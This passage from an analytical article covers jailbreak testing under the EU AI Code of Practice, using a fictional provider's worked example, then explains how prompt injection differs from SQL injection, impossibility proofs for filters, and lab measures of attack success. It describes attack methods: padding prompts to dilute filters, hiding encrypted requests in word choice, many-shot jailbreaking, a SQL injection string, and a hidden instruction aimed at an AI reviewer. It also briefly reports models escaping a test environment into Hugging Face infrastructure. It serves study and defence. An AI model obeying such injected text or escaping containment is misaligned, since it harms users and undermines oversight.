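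A fixed limit on attack success rates would have drawbacks. The rate depends on which attacks the testers try, how many attempts they allow and what they count as success, so a provider could meet a legal limit of 1% by choosing weak attacks. The same rate can also mean different levels of risk for different models. A 30% jailbreak rate on cyber requests adds little risk if the model can't help with a serious cyberattack even without safeguards. For a model that can, 1% may be too high, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

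Likewise, under Appendix 3, the more the release decision depends on a mitigation, the more broadly and deeply the provider must test it, including under jailbreaking. Measure 5.1 also ties robustness to how the provider releases the model. For example, an input filter may protect a closed model well but does nothing for an open-weight one.

Because of this flexibility, the AI Office has to show that the pass mark was too lenient or the tests too weak, which takes much more expertise than pointing to a figure the provider has missed.

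### A worked example

Alder, a fictional provider, is about to release a closed model that can read very long prompts. One of its cyber offence scenarios is a small criminal group using the model through the API to break into a company's network. Under Alder's Framework, a model reaches cyber tier 2 if it can complete at least 10 of 20 simulated break-ins without human help. Alder may release a tier 2 model only if no class of jailbreak succeeds more than 2% of the time. Alder chose both thresholds itself.

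Alder first tests the version with the fewest safeguards. The model completes 6 of the 20 break-ins with plain prompts and no tools, and 14 with the tools and extra time that a criminal group would give it. The first result would have put the model below tier 2, but only the second test meets the Code's standard for elicitation. The model is therefore in tier 2, and its release now depends on the safeguards.

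Next, Alder's testers try to jailbreak the finished product. Of 600 short harmful requests, 6 (1%) get through. When the testers put the same requests inside long, harmless text, 186 (31%) get through. The input filter gives each prompt a single score, and the harmless text dilutes it.

A product manager points out that only 3% of customers' prompts are that long. Weighted by ordinary traffic, the success rate is 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 31% = 1.9%, just under the limit. But attackers choose their prompts, and anyone who knows about the weakness will send long ones. Their success rate is 31% per attempt, and with five independent attempts the chance of at least one success is about 84%. The model fails because Alder's rule applies to each class of jailbreak.

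The manager then argues that a competitor already sells a similar model with worse safeguards. Some Frameworks have "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a provider take into account that competitors are releasing potentially unsafe systems. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that such clauses were only for exceptional circumstances and needed appropriate safeguards. A competitor's weak filter is hardly exceptional, and if it were enough, providers could excuse their own weak safeguards by pointing to each other.

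Alder postpones the release and changes the filter to score overlapping passages of a prompt separately. In a new test, 9 of 600 long prompts (1.5%) get through. The sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2.8%, so the true rate could still be above 2%. Alder then runs 3,000 attempts, of which 36 (1.2%) succeed, and the interval extends only to about 1.7%.

Even this covers only the kinds of padding that the testers tried. Alder therefore limits ordinary customers to shorter prompts and offers the full length only to vetted ones. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that evaluations have concentrated on standard releases and covered such "trusted access" programmes less consistently, although these programmes can change a model's risk. Alder must also assess the version it offers to vetted customers.

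These are the dates for Alder's documents and tests:

| Date in 2027 | Step | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Alder notifies the Commission and opens a call for outside evaluators | An early search; a public call of 20 business days is the example |
| 1 February | Alder confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before release |
| 8 February | The AI Office receives the Framework | Within five business days of confirmation |
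| 8 February to 5 March | Alder and an outside evaluator test the model | At least 20 business days for most risks |
| 15 March | Alder cancels the planned release | No release while a risk is unacceptable |
| 12 April | Alder releases the model and sends an interim Model Report | A report by the time of release |
| 3 May | Alder sends the full Model Report | Up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith |

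Alder must justify the decision in detail in its Model Report. It must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, how large the safety margin is, and what would make the justification fail, such as a new padding method that succeeds more than 2% of the time. The report must compare the risk with and without mitigations, describe the mitigations' limits, and include all results relevant to understanding the risk, so the 31% has to appear alongside the 1.2%. For each relevant evaluation, Alder attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Alder also includes the outside evaluator's report, if there is one, as far as confidentiality allows.

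Commitment 8 affects who at Alder can overrule the product manager. It requires a provider to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A provider can comply by giving oversight to a board committee and day-to-day management to executives such as the head of product. Under this arrangement, the executive in charge of support and monitoring, perhaps a chief risk officer, must not be responsible for research or product development. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports the person who gives assurance.

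The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, is devoted to this commitment. It interprets the text by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives providers a detailed checklist. The report concentrates on how to divide the four responsibilities, which it identifies as the area most in need of clarification. The division matters when, for example, a company's head of research also signs off the risk assessment, because the person deciding whether 31% is a problem would then have their own launch delayed if it were.

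### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the provider must keep gathering information about what the model can do and how people use it. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, rewarding people who report flaws, and watching public forums for signs of misuse. The provider must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

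The provider may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find, provided that they follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service and not misusing personal data. The provider can delay publication for at most 30 business days, unless publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A new jailbreak may well fall under that exception.

A provider must update the Model Report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will replace that model within a month. It must update the report sooner if the justification for releasing the model no longer holds.

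Commitment 9 deals with serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the type of harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

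The reporting period starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and the provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Providers have more time to report a death than a breach, perhaps because the drafters thought that an attack in progress was more likely to spread.

Suppose Alder learns on 2 June that criminals used a new kind of long prompt to get the model's help in breaking into and encrypting the billing records of an electricity company, without interrupting the power supply. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so Alder's first report is due by 7 June. If the criminals had permanently wrecked the company's control systems, the report would have been due by 4 June. A power cut that engineers repaired the same afternoon would be harder to classify, because the two-day deadline applies to disruption that is both serious and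 irreversible.

The first report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the response. Alder can submit the analysis of causes later, including the prompts the criminals used and the safeguards they bypassed. While the incident remains unresolved, an intermediate report is due at least every four weeks, so the first would be due by 5 July. If Alder resolves the incident on 9 July, the final report is due by 7 September. The new jailbreak may also have undermined the justification in the Model Report. If so, Alder must update the Model Report and reconsider whether the model can stay on the market in its present form.

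The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the information listed in the Code. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to report.

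Deadlines are useful only if the provider recognises an event as a serious incident. The Code limits signatories' discretion over when and how to report, but they still make the first judgement about what to report. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, complain that companies decide all three after an AI system breaks out of its test environment, which overstates the discretion signatories have. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI notified the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider that incident reportable under the Act but warn that future ones may not be.

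Near misses, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, have no separate reporting deadline. The provider must take them into account in its risk assessment and include related ones when it reports an actual incident. If Alder had caught the criminals at the first prompt, the AI Office might have heard about the new jailbreak only in the next update to the Model Report. Another gap, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, is that the EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation, so the provider itself explains why its safeguards failed.

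### Who signed and who refused

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic also signed. The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 in April. Eight companies, none of which develops a leading model, had disappeared from the list, and one had joined. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few signatories whose models pose systemic risk, so the total is a poor guide to how many companies it covers.

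Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to Euronews, the company objected that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which has the most demanding tests, and rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. xAI said it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but TechInformed reported that it had criticised the rest of the Code as "overreach". TechInformed also reported that no Chinese company had signed, and the September 2026 list of signatories did not include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot.

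A company that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act. Meta has to show by other means that it complies with Article 55, and the AI Office can use the Code as a guide to what to expect. This gives companies a practical reason to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration objected that the Commission was in effect forcing American companies to sign.

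CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that signing the Code gives providers a presumption of conformity, which the Digital Omnibus has since ruled out. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) makes the weaker claim that the Code is the default and straightforward way to show compliance.

### Is it too costly?

Meta's complaint about innovation is partly about cost. Providers have to pay for testers, computing power, outside evaluators and paperwork, and delay may cost them more. Four weeks of testing is a long time when competitors release new models every few months, though a provider can reduce the delay by starting to test before it finishes fine-tuning.

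How much of this is new depends on what companies already do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the third draft with passages from leading companies' public commitments and descriptions of their practices. Where a company already does what a measure requires, the Code adds little beyond documentation. CSET, however, judged that the final chapter went far beyond current industry practice. It cited a review in which fewer than half the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Companies that did little testing before have more work to do, but Article 55 requires much of that work in any case.

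The drafters acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and answered the objection about cost mostly in the Code itself. Besides the general principle of proportionality, the Code says that providers needn't repeat assessments that are still valid and may cover several related models in one report. Smaller companies can give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help. A provider may also use a cheaper method if it can show that the result is at least as safe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, made a more political case, calling the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs" in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that this was not true of every stakeholder.

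### Do providers judge themselves?

Critics on the other side think the Code leaves too much to the companies. In the worked example, Alder's original filter would have passed if the company had set its limit at 35%. CSET accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but points out that they must do so in advance, which stops them from relaxing the standard when a launch is at stake.

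That does constrain providers, but less than it seems to, because they can update their Frameworks at any time. They must explain each change in a log and send the new version to the AI Office, so the Office would notice if a provider raised a limit from 2% to 35% a week before a launch. The public might not, because signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". CSET criticises the chapter for this lack of transparency.

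Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access to documents is only part of the problem. Providers decide by their own criteria what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody compels them to disclose these decisions as choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy in which providers would record such decisions without having to make them in any particular way. The Code already does part of this, since it requires providers to justify the release decision in detail and keep a record of key decisions that the AI Office can see on request. It doesn't require a common format, though, and GovAI finds that differences in methods, baselines and reporting make providers' evaluations of biological risk hard to compare.

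The drafters' safeguards against self-serving judgements are outside evaluators, a duty to use state-of-the-art methods, and full disclosure to the AI Office. The value of disclosure depends on the people who read the documents, and the chairs praised the Code and called for far more staff. They also asked for a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. An employee who knows that testers left out long prompts can now report it through that tool.

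### Guidance and standards

The chairs wanted the Code reviewed about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office between reviews. Much of the discussion about how to apply the Code takes place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories chaired by the AI Office. At the July 2026 meeting that covered marginal-risk clauses, the AI Office also explained how data on actual use can supplement pre-release tests. Alder could use such data to check whether long prompts from ordinary accounts have started to resemble the ones that got past the first filter.

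European standards have not yet replaced the Code. The delayed standards that the Council of the EU cites as a reason for amending the AI Act are for high-risk systems, so they will not set the number of jailbreak attempts that the provider of a general-purpose model should make or the success rate it should tolerate. The Code lets signatories rely on international standards where these cover its requirements. Otherwise, the benchmark is the state of the art, which changes when someone publishes a better attack.

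## Theory: why a prompt attack differs from an attack on ordinary software

Software engineers have already dealt with one attack in which a user's text takes control of a program. Many websites send commands to their databases in a language called SQL. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command where the site expects a name or a search term. In a post for the National Cyber Security Centre, David C says these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. David C wrote the post to correct the many web security specialists who assume that prompt injection is the same kind of problem.

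### User text that becomes a database command

Suppose a library has a web page where visitors type an author's name to see the titles in its catalogue. When a visitor types Woolf, the page's program builds this command and sends it to the database:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf'`

The program has pasted the visitor's text between two quotation marks. The database treats whatever is between the marks as a name and everything else as part of the command. A visitor who types O'Brien therefore gets an error, because the apostrophe ends the name after the O and "Brien" is not a valid command. Another visitor types `Woolf' OR 'a' = 'a`, and the database receives this:

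`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Woolf' OR 'a' = 'a'`

The letter a always equals itself, so the condition is true for every book, and the page lists the whole catalogue. That is harmless in a public library, but the same mistake on a page that looks up a patient's medical record could expose every patient's record.

The remedy is a parameterised query. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

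`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database works out what this command does before it receives any of the visitor's text, so nothing the visitor types can change the command. The program then sends the text separately, and the database only compares it with the names in the author column. It looks for an author called "Woolf' OR 'a' = 'a" and finds none. The visitor who wanted O'Brien gets a list of books.

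### Why a language model has no such boundary

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with no attacker. A system prompt sets up Microsoft's Phi-3-medium as an email client and forbids it to act on requests found in emails. The user asks for a summary. In one of the emails, Daniel asks for ideas for a team event and for a reply with the subject "Confirm". The model issues the command to send the reply.

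The model received the system prompt and Daniel's email as the same kind of tokens. As its first step, a model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding. In a standard model, a given token has the same embedding wherever it comes from, so "send" in Daniel's email has the same embedding as "send" in the developer's rules. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages. About 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on how the software split the text into tokens.

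Role markers and word order do give the model clues about where a text came from. But to choose the next token, it still combines information from both sources in one weighted sum:

result = weighted contributions of trusted tokens + weighted contributions of untrusted tokens

The model cannot give Daniel's email a weight of zero, because then it couldn't summarise the email. The email therefore always has some influence on the calculation that produces either a summary or a command to send mail, since in David C's words "there is only ever 'next token'". As with the role ranking in gpt-oss, training makes the unwanted command less likely but does not rule it out.

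Zverev and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how well a model keeps instructions and data apart. In one test, the model has to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the testers add a request to say what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the stray question instead of treating it as part of the passage. The testers run each case twice, with the question once among the instructions and once in the data:

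separation score = cases answered only when the question is an instruction ÷ all cases answered when it is an instruction

A model that joined its instructions and data would score zero. On 9,160 test cases, GPT-4 scored 21%, or 95% when the prompt clearly marked off the data. GPT-4 had helped to write the cases, which may have raised its score, and even at 95% it answered the stray question in the data in hundreds of them. The models in this study are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

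Fritz (2025), one of that paper's co-authors, took the argument to the regulator in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models*, a short paper for an AI Office workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk. Fritz calls the separation of data and instructions a fundamental security requirement for IT systems. Current models don't meet it, and Fritz says it is unclear how to make them do so. Fritz accepts that testing is important but prefers mathematical guarantees where possible, because later attacks cannot break them. The paper's two examples are differential privacy, which limits how much a system can reveal about any one person's data, and certified robustness, which proves that certain changes to an input won't change the result. Neither guarantees protection against prompt injection, so for now a regulator has to rely on tests.

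The missing boundary is partly a design choice. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) changed several small models so that a token has a different embedding when it is data. They split the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotated each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). An attacker cannot fake this mark by typing, because the application adds it after the text arrives. Injection attacks succeeded less often but did not stop, since the model still has to learn what the mark means.

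ASIDE also requires the developer to know in advance which text is data. A database programmer always knows this, and so does the developer of a tool that only summarises emails. It is harder to know for a general assistant, because a user may say "do whatever Daniel asks", and Daniel's email then contains instructions that the model should follow.

Better separation would do little against jailbreaks. A jailbreaker is a user, and the model is supposed to follow users' instructions. The provider wants the model to refuse some of those instructions because of what they mean, regardless of who sent them.

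### From finding a flaw to proving the fix

A reviewer can find SQL injection by reading the code. The library's program has a limited number of lines that build database commands, and the reviewer can check whether each one pastes in the visitor's text. A model has no equivalent lines to check, because its behaviour comes from all its weights together. Rescorla points out that even a model's designers cannot reliably predict what it will do with a new input, however close that input is to the training examples. Testers therefore have to look for weaknesses by trying prompts, and ordinary users sometimes find one by accident.

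The O'Brien error happens every time, but many models pick at random among the most likely next tokens, so a prompt that fails once may work on the next attempt. If a reported jailbreak works 5% of the time, a provider that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work and might wrongly dismiss the report.

A programmer can repair the library's page by rewriting one line to use a parameterised query, and the rest of the site works as before. The provider of a model can act quickly by adding a filter or rewording the system prompt, but this leaves the weakness in the model. Fine-tuning can reduce the weakness, but it changes weights that the model also uses for other work. When Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models to ignore stray questions, the average separation score rose from 38% to 96%, but the models became less useful, answering 50% of the questions that were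 genuine instructions, down from 68%. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that a better training method might avoid this loss.

Retraining may also fix only the attack it was meant to stop. *The Cybersecurity Crisis of Artificial Intelligence* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2023) describes a role-play prompt, popular on Reddit, that got ChatGPT to ignore its rules. After an update made ChatGPT ignore that prompt, users got the same result from a near-copy with a different name.

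Closed models have one advantage over ordinary software that customers run themselves, because the provider can replace the model for all customers at once, while a software patch protects only those who install it. Open-weight models lack this advantage, because old copies stay in use.

A programmer can also show that a parameterised query works for every possible input, because the database fixes the command before any input arrives. This rules out one class of attack, though it doesn't prove that the rest of the website is secure. With a model, testers can check only a sample of inputs. A 20-word request with two choices for each word has 2^20 versions, or about a million, before anyone translates it or puts it into code.

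Pant and colleagues built a theorem on this point. It concerns "semantic-faithful control", which requires a model's decision to refuse a request or use a tool to depend on what a text means, not on its wording or encoding. They are right that training can cover only finitely many versions of a text, and that good behaviour on those does not guarantee good behaviour on the others. But this does not make perfect prevention "mathematically impossible", as they claim, because a model could behave properly on every version without anyone being able to prove it. The property is also a poor substitute for resistance to prompt injection. If a model sent Daniel's confirmation however Daniel phrased the request, its behaviour would depend only on meaning, and the injection would still have worked.

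Prompt attacks also require less skill. Someone attacking the library's page needs to know a little SQL or use a tool that generates it. Tsamados and colleagues stress that prompt injection needs no advanced technical knowledge, because the attacker can write in everyday language. This is true of simple attacks, but programs that search automatically for effective strings of characters take more expertise to build. Tsamados and colleagues also think that only a sophisticated attacker could get from a successful injection to an organisation's internal network unnoticed.

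### An impossibility proof for filters

If training cannot guarantee good behaviour, filtering out bad prompts before they reach the model may not solve the problem. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, some untrusted models have no adequate filter that works by passing or rejecting each prompt.

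The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time but that its author can finish quickly. In a tiny version, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the answer. The author, who chose 77, knows that it is 7 × 11 and can skip most of this work. Squaring ten times means raising 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. Knowing the factors lets the author replace that exponent with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 = 16. If the number has hundreds of digits and the puzzle calls for a billion squarings, the author's shortcut is still fast. Everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't help.

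The attack then works like this:

1. The attacker sets a puzzle and uses its answer as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a random string of zeros and ones.
2. A program hides the string in harmless text, such as a question about gardening, which it writes word by word. Where it would have tossed a coin between "roses" and "tulips", it uses the next digit of the string.
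3. The filter receives an ordinary-looking question about gardening. To discover the hidden request it would have to solve the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model recovers the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

The filter cannot tell this question from a harmless one, so it can block the attack only by blocking harmless questions about equally often.

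The proof assumes that the puzzle has no shortcut for outsiders, that harmless prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. The speed assumption is realistic for a provider that wants to check every request using little computation. Ball and colleagues add that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of who makes sure the filter is safe.

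The most restrictive condition concerns the model, which Ball and colleagues design to find and obey the hidden message. They concede that such a model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often led to real attacks. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money. People regarded the flaw as a theoretical curiosity until thieves used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. This is a good reason not to trust a filter blindly, but it is not evidence that Claude or GPT can decode messages of this kind, and the theorem gives no attack success rate for any real model.

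A similar theorem applies to filters on the model's output, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But it covers only cases where harm is hard to recognise, such as a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to judge, yet they conclude that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals". That conclusion follows from the proof if it is about guarantees for every model, but the proof doesn't show that a filter must fail on a particular commercial model, especially when the provider can also inspect the model's internal calculations.

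*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a narrower result about programs that rewrite prompts to make them safe. Such a program cannot make every output safe if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. The proof does not cover systems that may reject a prompt, as many filters do.

### Confining the damage

Many engineers therefore assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model, and they design the rest of the system accordingly. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", security jargon for a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" one and recommends limits that ordinary software enforces, whatever the model outputs. One simple rule is that a model reading a stranger's text should have only the permissions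 that the stranger would have. An assistant would then have no access to the user's private files while reading emails from the public.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) applies this idea to agents. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In one design, the first of two models sees the user's request and can use tools, while the second reads the untrusted text and has no tools. The system stores the second model's answer, and the first model can pass it on without reading it. If the user asked only for a summary, Daniel's email could not cause the system to send anything. As with a parameterised query, the system's actions are fixed before the untrusted text can affect them.

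This design is a strong answer to the impossibility arguments, because Pant and colleagues expressly exclude systems in which an outside program decides which tools may run. However, it makes the agent somewhat less flexible. The agent cannot do whatever Daniel asks, because the email must not determine its actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this trade-off and doubt that general-purpose agents based on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

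Confinement also works only against harmful actions. Rescorla gives the example of a paper with hidden text telling an AI reviewer to rate it highly. The corrupted rating is itself harmful, so restricting the reviewer's tools would not prevent the harm. Nor does confinement stop a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon, since a provider cannot take away a language model's ability to write text.

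### What a legal duty can demand

*SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, reports that researchers broadly agree the problem is "not solvable, only containable" in practice. David C, slightly more cautious, sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully solve it. A law that required providers to eliminate prompt attacks could therefore be impossible to obey with current models. The theorems don't rule out a new design that could meet such a requirement, but nobody has yet shown how to do so.

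A duty to reduce and contain the risk is different, because providers and developers already have mitigations that do both. The history of buffer overflows, another software flaw, suggests that imperfect measures can add up. In a buffer overflow, a program writes too much data into a section of memory, and the computer may run the excess as commands. Pant and colleagues describe about three decades of partial defences, which together made attacks much harder even though attackers learned to get round many of them.

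The lack of a complete defence against prompt attacks does not excuse every release. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The Code of Practice's rule against releasing a model with unacceptable risk follows similar reasoning.

The best defence against indirect injection is to limit which tools an assistant has and what it may do after reading a stranger's message. Article 55 of the AI Act is an awkward fit for this defence because it places duties on the model's provider, while the firm that builds an email assistant usually sets its limits. A provider that sells its own assistant controls both the model and the tools. A provider that sells only API access can train the model to resist hostile text and tell developers how to limit the assistant's permissions, but the developers have to set those limits themselves.

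## Laboratory experiments on prompt attacks and defences

Laboratory experiments supply most of the published figures on the strength of prompt attacks and of the defences against them.

### How an experiment produces a success rate

Researchers begin with a list of requests that the model ought to refuse. They pick a model and an attack, which might be a fixed template, a program that keeps rewriting a request until something works, or a person at a keyboard. A judge then decides whether each answer is harmful. There may be thousands of answers, so the judge is usually another language model. The result is a single figure:

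attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

Each of these choices can change the figure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attack as successful only when at least four of five judges ruled the answer harmful. One attack used a single persuasive message, with no second try. It worked 0.42% of the time on Claude Fable 5, 3.00% on Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Claude Fable 5.1, so it worked much more often on the newer Fable than on the older one. On Fable 5.1, it did almost as well as an attack that searches through many versions of a request. However, the strongest attack differed from model to model, so a ranking of models based on one attack may not hold for another.

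Automated judges make mistakes, and a program that learns from a judge's verdicts can exploit those mistakes instead of the model's weaknesses. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, therefore checked their successful attacks by hand. An attacking model may also refuse to attack. *ADVERSA* (2026) covers only five conversations with each target, and the attacker refused three times against Gemini 3.1 Pro but never against Claude Opus 4.6. Claude failed in two conversations and Gemini in one, but Gemini had faced fewer attacks.

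Experiments on indirect prompt injection need an agent that can use tools and a place to hide the attacker's text. AgentDojo, the standard benchmark, simulates office software, Slack, banking and travel booking. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with 35 attacker goals to make 629 test cases, and an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Researchers also count the ordinary tasks the agent completes, because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

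On the banking tasks in *The Same Zero* (2026), a defence that restricts the agent's tools stopped all 576 attacks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% with no defence. With a rule-based check on the agent's actions, 0.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 79.7% of its tasks. The confidence intervals for the two attack success rates overlap, so the test doesn't show that the first defence is more secure. The rule-based check's list of address fields also left out some that AgentDojo's email tool uses, such as cc and bcc. The attack success rate can be near zero despite such a gap if no test case exploits it.

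Researchers choose which attempts to count in the denominator, so a rate of 3% doesn't mean that 3% of conversations go wrong or that 3% of attackers succeed. Estimating either would require knowing how many people attack the model and how hard they try. The rate is more useful for comparisons, such as running the same attacks on one model with and without a filter.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

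chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 attempts and about 87% after 200 (1 − 0.99^200). To keep that chance below 10% over 200 attempts, the provider would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports success rates per attempt and per request for the same attacks. On Claude Sonnet 4, one attack that adapts to its target succeeded in 11.93% of single attempts, but on 44% of requests within the number of attempts allowed. On GPT-4o, the corresponding rates were 4.53% and 9%. A published success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

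The formula assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose instead that a model complies 2% of the time with half the requests in a test and never with the other half. The average is still 1%, but after 200 attempts per request the attacker has answers to only about 49% of the requests.

Requests in real test sets vary widely in difficulty, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how this affects the average. For any single request, the attacker's remaining chance of failure shrinks exponentially with repeated attempts, as in the formula. If a set contains enough very hard requests, the average improves more slowly and follows a power law, in which doubling one quantity always multiplies the other by the same factor.

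*Escaping Alignment* (2026) cautions that projecting from a small test set can exaggerate what a persistent attacker would achieve. After enough attempts, the model still refuses only the hardest request, and from then on the curve describes that one request. A larger set would probably contain harder ones.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, is the best-documented form of prompt stuffing. Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested it on models including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 in their 2024 conference paper, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. The standard version of the attack needed API access because the chat apps did not let users insert a made-up conversation history.

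Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions designed to bring out malign personality traits, about 128 examples were enough for every model tested. For harmful requests, the success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens.

The examples did not have to match the subject of the real request. For requests about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from a mixture of other subjects worked about as well as examples of deception. An attacker therefore doesn't need to already have samples of the dangerous information.

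Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which reveals changes even when the model still refuses every time. On average, this probability followed a power law:

−log(probability of the harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples. C reflects how unlikely the answer is at the start, α is the speed at which examples change that, and K is a limit that no number of examples can overcome. The following figures are invented, with α = 0.5 and K = 0, and show the probability before and after some safety training that doubles C:

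| Examples in the prompt | Before training (C = 8) | After training (C = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% |

After training, the model looks far safer on short prompts. But an attacker can restore the old probability by using four times as many examples, which long context windows make easy. To stop the attack at every length, training would have to reduce α to zero or raise K.

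Like the training in the table, ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely at the start but did not reduce α. Changing the layout of the examples, as an attacker might do to evade monitoring, also left α much the same.

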